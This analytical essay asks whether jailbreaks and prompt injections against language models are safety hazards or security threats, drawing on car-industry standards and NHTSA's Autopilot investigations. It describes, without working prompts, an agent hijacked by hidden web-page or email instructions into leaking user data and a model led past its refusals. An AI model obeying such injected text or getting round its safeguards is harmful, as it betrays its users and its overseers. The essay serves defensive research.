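# Whether jailbreaks and adversarial inputs to general-purpose AI are safety hazards or security threats

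## What jailbreaks and adversarial inputs are, and what safety and security mean

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets an AI model to produce something its safeguards exist to prevent, such as help with making a weapon. The word applies mostly to general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, which can do many kinds of task and which other firms can build into many products. Researchers disagree about whether safety or security engineering should deal with jailbreaks. Safety engineers try to prevent products from hurting people when they fail, or when customers misuse them in ways the maker should have expected. Security engineers protect products against attackers. Car makers deal with both problems, using one standard for foreseeable misuse (ISO 21448) and another for attacks on the vehicle (ISO/SAE 21434). Whether the same split would suit language models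 is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on what people mean by "safety" and "security".

### Safeguards and why they fail

A safeguard is any measure that a developer or operator takes to stop a model from giving harmful help. The developer trains the model, and the operator, often a different company, builds a product on it. Safeguards are necessary because a model trained on a very large body of text picks up all kinds of abilities, including some that its developer would rather it did not use.

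The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) surveys these measures in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. During training, the developer can teach the model to refuse certain requests. Before release, testers can try to get around the refusals. After release, the operator can put standing instructions before each conversation (the "system prompt"), run a second model that screens inputs and outputs, log activity, ban accounts, check identities, or limit how many queries a user may send. None of these measures is completely reliable. Screening models have their own weaknesses and may fail on the same inputs as the model they screen, and testing can miss weaknesses that someone with more time, money or luck would find.

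NIST gives two general explanations for why trained refusal fails. The first is that developers train a model both to follow users' instructions and to refuse some of them, and an input can exploit the fact that these goals sometimes conflict. The second is that training for ability covers far more kinds of text than training for refusal, so the model can process some kinds of input that its refusal training did not include. In both cases, the weakness is in the model before anyone attacks it. Engineers call such a weakness a vulnerability if an adversary can exploit it. A jailbreak that works across a wide range of harmful requests is called a universal jailbreak. It is more serious than other jailbreaks because whoever finds one can pass it on to people who could not have found it themselves.

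### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator or user did not authorise. This works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. NIST compares it to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database treats what a visitor types into a form as a command. The injection is indirect when the text is in content the model reads, such as a web page, an email or a shared document. The attacker then does not need to use the product, and the person harmed is often its user.

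People confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) kept seeing one term where the writer meant the other, so he wrote a post titled "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing". Some of the confusion is excusable because the categories overlap. NIST classes a jailbreak as a "direct prompting attack", meaning one that the system's main user carries out. The same class includes direct prompt injection, where the user's text overrides the application designer's instructions. In *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) separate the two by aim, with an injection taking over the system's task and a jailbreak getting past the limits on harmful content. They add that one often leads to the other, as when injected text takes over a model and then has it use its tools unsafely.

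The most exact attempt at a boundary concerns AI agents, which are models that can use tools to read files, send messages or buy things. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, look at where an instruction came from and whether the resulting action serves the user's goal. If a user tells an agent to follow an online recipe and the page tells it to bake at 350°F, the instruction comes from a stranger but serves the user's goal, so nothing is wrong. If the agent is summarising customer emails and one of them tells it to send all the customer data to an outside address, the instruction also comes from a stranger but serves only the stranger, which makes it an indirect prompt injection.

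In a jailbreak, by contrast, the instruction passes this scheme's check on its source because the user has logged in properly, but its goal is one that the model should not pursue in any context. Siu and colleagues give the example of an authenticated researcher who asks a biology agent for help with a biological weapon. Direct prompt injection falls in between. For example, a customer might get a service agent to reveal the company's pricing method. The operator forbids this, but it would be proper if an internal auditor asked.

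Even this boundary is less clear than it looks in the formulas. In another of their examples, a recipe page tells a cooking agent which of the user's payment methods to charge. Siu and colleagues call that a violation because only the user should make that choice. But their formal definition allows an outside instruction whenever the action serves the user's goal, and paying for the ingredients does. So what counts as injection depends on how narrowly one describes the user's goal.

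### The older adversarial examples

Jailbreaks and prompt injections are both adversarial inputs, which are inputs that someone makes on purpose to cause a wrong or forbidden output. An older kind is the adversarial example against image classifiers, programs that label pictures. An attacker changes a picture slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, and the program mislabels it. NIST defines the adversarial example more broadly, as a modified sample that makes a machine learning model misclassify or misbehave once it is in use.

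Some methods for attacking classifiers carried over directly to language models. Researchers use adapted versions of them to search automatically for text that gets past a model's refusals, and text found using a freely downloadable model sometimes works on a closed commercial one.

Jailbreaks cause a different kind of failure, though. An attack on a classifier makes it give a wrong answer, whereas a jailbroken language model may give a correct answer that it was supposed to withhold. NIST's categories for attacks on older, predictive systems are based on what the attacker wants to damage: the availability of the system, its integrity (whether it does what it should), or the privacy of the information in it. To cover the different kind of failure in generative models, NIST adds a fourth aim, "misuse enablement", in which the attacker gets round restrictions that the system's owner has placed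 on its use, such as those meant to stop it producing output that could harm others.

### Three cases

Three invented cases make these differences easier to keep hold of.

In Case A, a distressed person has a long conversation with a chatbot and eventually receives dangerous advice. The person has not tried to bypass any safeguards and may not know that they exist.

Case B is a jailbreak in the ordinary sense. An account holder wants help harming other people, knows that the model should refuse, and deliberately words the request to avoid a refusal.

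Case C is an example of indirect prompt injection. A user asks an AI agent to do a routine job on the web, and one of the pages it reads contains hidden instructions. The agent drops the user's job and does what the page's author wants, such as sending the user's files to a stranger.

### Safety and security, defined twice

A hazard is a potential source of harm, whatever triggers the harm. A threat is a potential cause of harm that works through an adversary's deliberate action. Dangerous advice from a chatbot is a hazard in both Case A and Case B, but only Case B involves a threat.

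The literature separates safety from security in two ways, and writers do not always make clear which they are using. The first is by cause, where safety covers accidents and security covers intentional harm. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) argues that the field should adopt this distinction. The second is by what needs protecting, where safety protects people from the system and security protects the system and its assets (the model's weights, its data, its continued running) from people. The International AI Safety Report of 2025, in the passages that Lin and colleagues quote, comes close to the second usage. It includes preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes" under safety, and uses security for resilience to "technical interference" such as cyberattacks or leaks.

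| Case | Who writes the harmful or triggering input | Who gets hurt | Label by cause | Label by what needs protecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The distressed person, with no wish to get round anything | The same person | Safety | Safety |
| B | The account holder, on purpose | Other people | Security | Safety |
| C | A stranger, through a web page | The user | Security | Mainly security, since the stranger takes over the agent |

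The choice of definition makes little difference to how Cases A and C are classified, but it does affect Case B, which fits awkwardly under each definition on its own.

Judged by cause, a jailbreak by an account holder who means to do harm is a security threat. But the usual security measures, such as passwords, encryption and access rights, are meant to keep out unauthorized people, and this person is a customer. A login check can confirm only that the user is the account holder. Intent is also hard to infer from text, since a novelist, a hired tester and a would-be poisoner might send the same words. The weakness in the model is the same in each case, and presumably so is the repair.

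There is also some evidence that clever wording accounts for only part of the unsafe answers. MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, tested eight open-weight systems (ones whose weights anybody can download) on harmful requests, first in plain words and then in the form of known jailbreaks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports unsafe answers to 11.08% of the plain requests and 18.65% of the disguised ones. The smaller systems got worse by about 21 percentage points, while three of the larger ones gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. The 11.08% figure is not a rate for everyday use, because the testers chose the requests partly by screening how models responded to them, and the automated judges tended to mark safe answers as unsafe. Still, the unsafe rate for plain requests was more than half the rate under attack. Maple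 and colleagues accordingly treat the hazard (what harm might result) and the attack (how someone brings it about) as separate dimensions, so that any attack can be used for any hazard. Each test consists of a single prompt and a single reply, so the results don't apply to the long conversation of Case A.

Under the second definition, which depends on what needs protecting, the jailbreak is a safety problem. The people the account holder means to hurt are neither customers nor owners of the system, and the developer's weights, data and service are all intact afterwards. But it seems odd to treat as a malfunction something that a person caused deliberately and will probably attempt again once the developer has fixed it. The jailbreak could still count as a security problem if the safeguard itself is an asset that the account holder has damaged. Lin and colleagues leave room for this, since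 their list of assets includes the critical functions that an AI system performs. But almost any forbidden output that somebody wanted would then be a security breach, and the second definition would start to give the same answers as the first. Lin and colleagues argue for a clean line between safety and security but list misuse on both sides of it, which perhaps reflects this difficulty.

### Why the label matters

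The choice between "safety" and "security" has practical consequences. A safety team starts from a list of harmful behaviours and asks how bad and how likely each one is, while a security team starts from assets and attackers and asks which attacks are feasible. The label also determines who must fix the problem, which legal duty applies, and whether blame falls on the maker of a weak product or on the person who abused it. Zhang and colleagues argue that security threats more often lead to technical countermeasures, while responses to safety harms have to wait for platform policy, cooperation between institutions, and legislation. If they are right, a developer who files Case B under safety rather than security may get a slower response to the same weakness.

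## How the car industry separates misuse from attack

Car makers have had to settle in writing which failures count as safety problems and which as security problems, and they divide the work among three standards. ISO 26262 covers faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse, as well as systems that work as built but are not good enough for the situation. ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks. ISO is the International Organization for Standardization, and SAE International is an association of engineers in the vehicle industries. The standards are voluntary, although some car makers require their suppliers to follow them.

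### One dangerous event, three standards

Suppose a car with automatic emergency braking stops hard on a clear motorway and the car behind runs into it. At least three things could have gone wrong.

ISO 26262 covers both failed parts and programming mistakes. Its subject is "functional safety", meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from systems that malfunction. According to *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), engineers who follow the standard analyse hazards, set safety goals, and rate how strictly they must develop and test each part. But the standard is based on the assumption that a car is safe if everything in it works as specified.

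That assumption can be wrong. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) gives the example of a braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway, even though every component works as designed. The cause is a functional insufficiency, which is either a gap in the specification or a limit of performance. A gap might be an unusual road sign that the designers never listed, so the car cannot process it, and a performance limit might be a sensor that cannot see far enough. A system has "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF, when no unreasonable risk remains from such insufficiencies. ISO wrote the standard for functions that use complex sensors and algorithms to understand their surroundings, and notes that its concerns apply especially to machine learning.

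The third possibility is that somebody sent the braking command. ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), covers this case. It defines cybersecurity as a condition in which a vehicle's assets are sufficiently protected against threats.

The introduction to ISO 21448 has a table that matches the causes of dangerous events to the standards that cover them. ISO 26262 covers faults. ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, including those of AI algorithms, as well as confusing controls and displays. The two standards together cover "reasonably foreseeable misuse" by the driver or by other people on the road. Only ISO/SAE 21434 covers an "attack exploiting vehicle security vulnerabilities". The scope of ISO 21448 also excludes cybersecurity threats.

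Real failures don't always fit the table, even without an attack. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sorts failures of outward-looking sensors by root cause. A radar amplifier that weakens with age belongs mainly under ISO 26262, while dirt on the radar's cover belongs under ISO 21448. But a cracked lens that lets moisture condense inside belongs partly under each, and a sensor that loses calibration with age could go under either, depending on how engineers analyze it.

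### From triggering condition to harm

ISO 21448 describes an accident as a chain of causes. A triggering condition, which is a specific circumstance in a driving situation, activates a functional insufficiency, and the car then behaves hazardously. This behaviour creates a hazard, but harm follows only if someone is in a position to get hurt and nobody regains control in time. In the motorway example, the triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle, the insufficiency is the software's poor accuracy, and the hazardous behaviour is the needless braking. Harm also requires another car close behind.

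A weakness in one part does not always cause hazardous behaviour by itself. If the camera mistakes the sign for a car but the radar detects nothing on the road, the system may correctly ignore the camera. ISO therefore distinguishes insufficiencies that lead directly to hazardous behaviour from those that do so only in combination with others.

Misuse can enter the chain at two points. Direct misuse helps cause the hazardous behaviour. In ISO's example, a driver turns on a highway function in a town, and the car fails to react to a stop sign. ISO treats the driver's action as a possible triggering condition because it starts the chain. The action counts as misuse even if the car could have used its location to block the function.

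Indirect misuse makes hazardous behaviour harder to control, or makes the resulting crash worse. One of ISO's examples concerns a "Level 2" highway assistant, which steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road and stands ready to take over. A driver who falls asleep does not cause the car to steer badly, but cannot correct the steering when it goes wrong. Unbuckling a seat belt while the car drives itself is also indirect misuse, because it cannot cause a crash but may make the passenger's injuries worse.

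When indirect misuse contributes to harm, the car has usually failed twice. ISO describes a highway assistant with a camera that watches the driver. For a crash to happen, the driver must be inattentive, something must prevent the camera from detecting this, and something else must make the car take a wrong path. The camera's failure is itself a functional insufficiency, and the maker has to look for it in the same way as it looks for bad steering. A maker that follows ISO 21448 therefore can't dismiss a crash by blaming the driver's inattention.

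### Where misuse ends

ISO 21448 defines misuse as "usage in a way not intended by the manufacturer or the service provider". A note to the definition excludes deliberate alterations to the system and use of the system "with the intention to cause harm". The standard's scope also excludes "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use", which ISO calls feature abuse.

ISO therefore assigns foreseeable misuse to ISO 21448 and attacks to ISO/SAE 21434, but it does not assign feature abuse to any standard. The scope of ISO 21448 excludes feature abuse, and its table of causes has no row for it.

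The wording also leaves unclear where misuse becomes feature abuse. Acting on purpose can't be enough to count as feature abuse, because ISO classes turning on a highway function in a town as misuse, and the driver may know that the manual forbids it. The passenger presumably unbuckles on purpose too. The difference must depend on the word "clearly", which is not one of ISO's defined terms.

In the withdrawn first version, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), feature abuse meant "intentional alteration to the system operation", which sounds like tampering. The final draft of the current standard, whose scope appears in GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *Road vehicles*, widened this to any intentional action that clearly violates the intended use. Its one example was a "substitute hand" that fools the system for checking that the driver's hands are on the wheel.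 ISO kept the wider definition when it published the standard in 2022 but dropped the example from the scope, perhaps because it had changed its mind about fake hands, or perhaps only to shorten the scope.

ISO/SAE 21434 is the obvious candidate to take over feature abuse, and parts of its text would allow this. It defines an attack as a "set of deliberate actions to realize a threat scenario", and an attacker as any person or group that carries one out. A threat scenario is something that could cause an asset to lose a property, such as its integrity, and so harm a road user. Road users include the motorist and the vehicle's owner. Someone who fakes a hand on the wheel arguably corrupts the signal from the monitoring system, and so could count as an attacker on their own car.

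However, the same standard says that its analyses explore what "adversarial actors with malicious intent" might do. A driver who wants to look at a phone is not malicious. The standard mentions misuse only as an example of a weakness in operating procedures, alongside poor user training.

The remaining standards fit feature abuse less well. ISO 26262 deals with faults, and a sensor that someone has fooled is not faulty in that sense. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), contains a section on preventing misuse after the car is on the road, but it builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 and leaves hazard analysis to them. So none of the four standards clearly covers feature abuse.

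Deliberate harm with an unaltered car also fits neither category. Someone who sends a self-driving car into a crowd without hacking it has not exploited a security vulnerability, and ISO's definition of misuse excludes anyone who means to cause harm. Case B, in which an account holder words a request to avoid a refusal, has something in common with both gaps.

The wording of these standards may change soon. ISO's catalogue lists ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), as due for revision. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), has been at the same stage since February 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute, ISS. Britain's standards body, BSI, lists ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles. Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), as under review.

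### Hazard analysis and threat analysis

A safety engineer would analyse the braking system using hazard analysis and risk assessment, which part 3 of ISO 26262 describes. A security engineer would use threat analysis and risk assessment, from ISO/SAE 21434.

The safety engineer starts with the function and asks how it could behave dangerously, for example by braking when it shouldn't. The engineer then rates this behaviour in particular driving situations for severity (how badly people could get hurt), exposure (how often the car is in that kind of situation) and controllability (how likely the driver or somebody else is to prevent the harm). Together, the ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, with D the strictest, although the least risky cases need no special level. The engineer also writes a safety goal, such as "the car must not brake hard without reason".

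The security engineer starts with assets, such as the message that tells the brakes to act. The integrity of this message matters because a forged one could cause the same collision. The engineer describes the damage and how somebody might compromise the asset, and works out the paths an attacker could take. For the ratings that follow, *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) lists four levels of impact, from negligible to severe, and four levels of attack feasibility, from very low to high.

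| Step | Hazard analysis (ISO 26262) | Threat analysis (ISO/SAE 21434) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A function and the ways it could behave dangerously | An asset and the property worth protecting |
| What could happen | Dangerous behaviour in a particular driving situation | Damage to a road user, and the compromise that leads to it |
| How bad it would be | Severity of injury | Impact on safety, finances, operation and privacy |
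| How likely it is | Exposure and controllability | How easily an attacker could follow each path |
| Result | A safety goal with an integrity level | A risk value from 1 to 5, and a decision to avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk |

The standard does not prescribe a method for rating feasibility, but its annex offers three examples. One adds up ratings for the time, expertise and equipment an attack would need, how much the attacker would have to know about the component, and the window of opportunity. If several paths lead to the same compromise, the standard suggests using the rating of the easiest one.

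The two methods use the same standard to rate the severity of injury. According to *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023), security engineers have to derive their safety impact rating from part 3 of ISO 26262. That is also the only document that ISO/SAE 21434 lists as a normative reference, meaning that its content counts as part of the standard's requirements. So the two teams should agree on how bad the collision would be, whatever caused it. Any disagreement would be about likelihood, because the safety engineer estimates how often a situation arises on the road, while the security engineer estimates how hard it would be for a person to bring it about.

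*Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) instead proposes a model that takes the impact rating from CAPEC, a public catalogue of attack patterns with a severity for each. This makes the analysis more uniform, but CAPEC rates types of attack, and the same type could cause a serious crash in one car and a nuisance in another.

ISO 21448 handles likelihood differently, by having the maker choose an acceptance criterion, perhaps from traffic statistics, such as no more than one accident in a certain number of kilometres. The maker then sets a testing target, such as no hazardous behaviour in an endurance run of a given length. Both numbers describe how often something happens in ordinary driving, so they don't cover what a determined person could make happen.

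Hazard analysis and threat analysis can each miss what the other finds, so *SaSeVAL* (2021) describes a cross-check in which safety experts compare the hazardous events in their analysis with the damage scenarios in the threat analysis. The comparison can reveal consequences missing from the hazard analysis, as one would expect, since hazard analysis is about injury and threat analysis also counts financial loss and loss of privacy. The cross-check also works in the other direction, because safety engineers are supposed to consider cybersecurity threats as possible sources of hazards.

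### Who does the work inside a car maker

The standards assign duties to the company, which decides who carries them out. Car makers commonly have separate functional safety and cybersecurity teams, each with its own documents.

The safety documents begin with the hazard analysis and safety goals and end with a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. For SOTIF, the maker also has to evaluate known and unknown dangerous scenarios, recommend whether to release the function, and monitor it for problems once customers are using it. ISO added the clause on this monitoring in 2022. Because SOTIF work overlaps with functional safety, ISO 21448 has a section on managing the two together.

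ISO/SAE set more explicit demands on management. The company must have a cybersecurity policy in which its executives commit to managing the risks, and it must give the people who do the work specific responsibilities and the authority to carry them out. Independent auditors check the company's rules and processes. For a system such as the brakes, engineers write a cybersecurity case, which resembles a safety case but argues that the security risks are not unreasonable. When a supplier builds part of the system, the maker and the supplier agree in writing on who does which security tasks. After development, the maker still has to monitor for new attack methods, respond to incidents, and manage vulnerabilities until it stops supporting the system.

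Security is also a legal requirement in many countries. UN Regulation 155, which the EU and others apply when they approve new types of vehicle, requires manufacturers to show the approving authority that they have a cybersecurity management system, which is a set of processes for finding, assessing and treating cyber risks over the life of the vehicle. driftsys' *ISO-21434*, a short reference page for developers, describes the engineering standard ISO/SAE 21434 as the basis for complying with the regulation.

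The same ISO subcommittee prepared ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and, jointly with an SAE committee, ISO/SAE 21434, so the split between safety and security does not come from a rivalry between standards bodies. The subcommittee's members presumably knew what each document did and did not cover. ISO/SAE 21434 encourages coordination between security engineers and other experts, but only as something that "can support" the analysis.

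### A sticker on a road sign

Suppose a sticker on a speed limit sign makes a car's camera read the wrong limit. If somebody put it there without thinking about cars, the case falls under ISO 21448. The sign is part of the car's surroundings, the sticker is a triggering condition, and the insufficiency is that the software can't read a partly covered sign. If somebody designed the sticker to fool the camera, it looks like an attack, because it deliberately corrupts information the car relies on. ISO 21448 then excludes the case, because the standard doesn't cover cybersecurity threats.

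The car behaves the same way in both cases, and an engineer who later finds the sticker may not know why it is there. This resembles the hidden instructions in Case C, where a stranger also changes something that the system will read.

A car's poor reading of road signs can be a security vulnerability even though the attacker never touches the car and encryption or passwords would make no difference, since a camera has to look at whatever is in front of it. A vulnerability is an exploitable weakness, and ISO/SAE define a weakness as any "defect or characteristic that can lead to undesirable behaviour". Poor sign reading fits that definition, and it becomes a vulnerability if someone might exploit it. The same flaw can therefore be a functional insufficiency for the safety team and a vulnerability for the security team.

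At least one group of researchers has applied the safety process to attacks of this kind. *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* (2021) argues that the SOTIF idea of a performance limitation is suited to assessing whether a car stays safe when an attacker compromises some of its sensors. The framework follows the SOTIF cycle of describing the system, finding hazardous scenarios, changing the design to reduce them, and repeating. The paper explains that it does not use ISO/SAE 21434 because that standard manages risk during development and leaves out specific attacks. The paper appeared a few months before the final version of the standard, but the published text does not prescribe particular technical solutions either. The approach seems good for deciding how much a car should depend on a single sensor. It is less useful for predicting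 which attacks to expect, which is the purpose of threat analysis.

ISO/PAS 8800 treats errors of an AI system partly as malfunctions, under an adapted ISO 26262, and partly as functional insufficiencies, under an extended ISO 21448. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI model and the AI system around it, while ISO 26262 still applies to the complete vehicle function and to the parts without AI. The sign-reading model would therefore come under the safety documents in any case.

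The introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 also has a table of related publications, which includes ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 but not ISO/SAE 21434. The omission does not mean much, because the table covers publications on AI safety and would not necessarily include a cybersecurity standard. But an engineer who starts from the AI specification will find references to the two safety standards and has to learn about the cybersecurity standard some other way.

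A carmaker that applied all of these documents would probably analyze the sticker twice. Its safety engineers would ask how often signs are dirty, damaged or covered, and its security engineers would ask how easily someone could make a sticker that causes the camera to misread a sign. Both teams might well recommend the same fix, such as comparing the camera's reading with a map.

### Drivers who defeat the monitor, and drivers who don't need to

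The second boundary case concerns systems that check whether a driver is paying attention. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has had to act on both misuse and attack involving these systems. It enforces American law on vehicle defects and does not apply ISO's definitions, but its cases show how the distinction works in practice.

Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so the driver must supervise it at all times. The car used to check for the driver's hands on the steering wheel and give a warning when it detected none. Some drivers disliked these warnings, which a product called Autopilot Buddy could stop. Fleishman (2018), in *Device That Fools Tesla's Autopilot Is in Government's Crosshairs*, describes a magnetic device that clamps onto the wheel and makes the car register the driver as being in control.

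In June 2018, NHTSA (2018) sent the seller a cease and desist letter. The agency said that the device's main function was to disable a safety feature and that the device could put customers and other road users at risk. It could act against the seller because it regulates motor vehicle equipment, which includes devices added to cars after purchase. The company had until June 29 to respond and certify that it had ended all US marketing, sales and distribution of the device.

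The device is very close to the substitute hand in ISO's draft, and a driver who clamps a magnet to the wheel does so deliberately, so its use is feature abuse. That would put it outside ISO 21448, and under ISO/SAE 21434 the car's own driver would have to count as the attacker. A regulator with power over the seller, rather than either standard, stopped the sale.

Most drivers in the later Tesla cases did nothing so elaborate. NHTSA first investigated Autopilot after a fatal crash in May 2016, when a Model S hit a tractor trailer crossing the highway. By the end of that investigation, Tesla had added a "strike out" rule that disabled Autopilot for the rest of the drive if the driver ignored the warnings. NHTSA closed the case because it had not identified a defect trend, but noted that this did not rule out a defect.

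NHTSA opened a new investigation in August 2021, following crashes into vehicles at emergency scenes, and expanded it in June 2022. According to the agency's *PE21-020 Upgrade to EA22-002 Detailed Summary*, the purpose of the expansion was to find out whether Autopilot might undermine the driver's supervision. NHTSA was thus assuming that drivers will sometimes stop watching, and examining whether the car's design makes this more likely.

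The closing summary, NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), covers 956 crashes reported up to August 30, 2023. The agency set 489 of them aside, for instance because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, or Autopilot was not in use. The remaining 467 fell into three groups:

- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to.
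- In 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched off the automatic steering by accident.

Not all 467 crashes are cases of misuse, although news reports sometimes blur this. Quartz, for example, reported that the software had required too little attention from drivers in all 467. NHTSA made a narrower claim, that foreseeable driver misuse "played an apparent role" in at least 13 fatal crashes and many more with serious injuries. The 13 fatal crashes, in which 14 people died, were all among the 211 frontal collisions.

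The accompanying analysis, NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), explains why the agency thought attentive drivers could have avoided the collisions. NHTSA had enough data on 109 of the frontal crashes to measure how long the hazard was visible. In 59 of these, the driver could have seen it for at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 for ten seconds or more. In another set of 135 incidents, 82 percent of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash.

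These drivers had also met Tesla's requirements for showing that they were engaged, and nothing in the analysis suggests that they needed a magnet to do so. They passed the monitoring system's checks while not watching the road, which is the kind of failure that ISO 21448 describes in its example of the highway assistant and the camera. A check that an inattentive driver can pass without trying is also easy to defeat on purpose, so the same insufficiency may let through both drivers who fake a hand on the wheel and drivers whose attention has wandered.

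NHTSA also compared Tesla's system with those of other makers and called Tesla an "industry outlier" because it combined a weak check on the driver with a system that allowed the car to do a lot. Autopilot switched off its steering when the driver tried to correct it, whereas the other systems tested let the driver steer and then resumed. The agency also thought the name "Autopilot" could lead people to trust the car too much. Each of these features helps make the driver's inattention foreseeable, though not acceptable.

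On December 12, 2023, Tesla filed a recall of all its models equipped with any version of Autopilot. NHTSA's investigation covered 2,031,220 vehicles. In the filing, Tesla said that the system's controls might be insufficient to prevent driver misuse, and promised a remedy that would improve the warnings and make it clearer whether the system was on. In April 2024, NHTSA closed its investigation and opened a query into whether the remedy worked. According to Quartz, it opened the query because some vehicles had crashed after receiving the update and because it had concerns from its own preliminary tests.

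Tesla doesn't learn of every crash with Autopilot engaged, because its cars mainly report crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and only when they have a working connection. For many of the crashes after August 2022, NHTSA relied on Tesla's written accounts. The agency therefore does not offer a reliable crash rate, and the crash figures do not show whether drivers using Autopilot crash more or less often than others. NHTSA bases its argument on the pattern of the crashes and the comparison with other makers' designs.

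The regulator pursued the company that sold Autopilot Buddy, which let drivers bypass the safeguard. In the recall, the carmaker had to improve the safeguard, even though its customers had ignored the instruction to pay attention.

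## The case for the same division in general-purpose AI

The best argument for dividing the work on language models as car makers do is that accidents and adversaries call for different tools. Lin and colleagues want the AI field to separate safety from security by intent. They define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or surroundings, and AI security as its resilience to intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. They use an example from computer networks to argue that one set of tools can't do both jobs.

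### Noise and forgery

Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line that sometimes changes a character. To help him catch such errors, she adds a checksum, a short value that anyone can calculate from the message. Suppose the message is 2, 5, 1 and the checksum is the sum of the digits, 8. If noise turns the 5 into a 6, Bob adds up the digits, gets 9 and knows there was an error. Lin and colleagues use a real checksum, the cyclic redundancy check (CRC), which takes more arithmetic and catches more errors, but anyone can calculate it too.

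Suppose Eve, who controls the line, wants Bob to receive a different message. She changes the 5 to a 6, recalculates the checksum and replaces the 8 with a 9. Bob checks the message and finds nothing wrong. A longer checksum would not help, because Eve can calculate it as easily as Alice can. Alice needs a message authentication code, a value that depends on both the message and a secret key she shares with Bob. Without the key, Eve can only guess the code for her altered message.

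Cars use both tools. AUTOSAR, a partnership of car makers and suppliers that writes shared software specifications, uses message authentication codes to protect critical data on a car's internal networks. Its *Requirements on E2E Communication Protection* separately covers corruption of safety-related data. *Full-protocol safety analysis of CINNAMON*, by Dariz, Costantino and Matteucci, describes the two layers. One security profile adds a 24-bit authentication code, which a random guess would match about once in 17 million attempts, and 8 bits that help detect old messages sent again. One safety profile adds its own counter and an 8-bit CRC. A message on the older type of car network carries only 64 bits of data, so the security fields alone take up half of it.

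An authentication code usually catches random noise too, but it does not fully replace the checksum. Dariz and colleagues propose merging the two layers, partly to save space, but they explain that a keyed code's ability to catch random errors varies with the key and the message, and that in the worst case it gives no protection against them. *A Joint Safety and Security Analysis of message protection for CAN bus* (2018) also finds that the worst combination of key and message greatly weakens error detection, although on average only the length of the code matters. With a merged check, engineers must also work out whether a rejected message was an attack or a fault. The tool for adversaries is therefore not simply a stronger version of the tool for accidents, which supports Lin and colleagues.

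The example fits Case C, the web page with hidden instructions, better than Case B, the account holder who words a request to avoid a refusal. In Case C, the model treats a stranger's text like the user's own instructions, so a reliable way to tell them apart would help if the model acted on the difference. In Case B, the account holder corresponds to Alice. The message is authentic and arrives unchanged, but the problem is what Alice wants, which a key can't detect. The more general lesson, that a defence against chance may fail against somebody who knows how it works, still applies to Case B.

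### Owners, skills and budgets

Lin and colleagues also give practical reasons for the division. It lets researchers concentrate on suitable methods, funders see which kind of risk their money addresses, and regulators ask for testing before release in one set of rules and incident response in another. They compare the two fields to a building's structure and its locks, neither of which can substitute for the other. This is a reason for separate budgets, because a company that has spent heavily on one field may still have neglected the other.

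Safety and security also each have established methods. Safety teams can use training from human feedback, content filters, confidence thresholds, and emergency shutdown. Security teams can use access control, checks on inputs, encryption, and training on examples of attacks.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, uses a similar division for the most severe harms. It groups risks partly by which actor, if any, has bad intent, because the countermeasures differ. When an AI system causes harm by mistake, there is no adversary, and the researchers expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to reduce the risk a great deal. When a user is the adversary, they consider what such a person might plausibly do, test whether the model is capable enough to help, and then have a "red team" try to defeat the safeguards. Since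 a real attacker may put in more effort than the testers can, they give the red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards. They also recommend keeping the red team separate from the people who built the safeguards. Measuring how often a chatbot makes arithmetic errors doesn't require these arrangements.

Jailbreaks make the work harder to divide than these examples suggest. Lin and colleagues list content filters as safety tools but put defence against jailbreaks, which get past those filters, under security. One team would then build the safeguard, and another would be responsible when it fails. In a car, security engineers can protect the message that operates the brakes without redesigning the brakes, but fixing a jailbreak may well mean more refusal training, which is the safety team's job. Shah and colleagues avoid this problem by including refusal training, monitoring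 and access limits among their measures against misuse. They also say that their groups overlap and that mixed cases need measures from more than one.

### Carrying the concepts over

Most of the automotive concepts have a fairly natural counterpart in language models.

**Functional insufficiency.** A developer's rules on what the model should refuse might omit a kind of dangerous advice, which would be a gap in the specification. A model that refuses a request in one wording but grants it in another has a performance limitation. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) argues that the ISO 21448 approach seems well suited to trained models, whose training data takes the place of a detailed specification. But the argument depends on the model working within a given operating domain.

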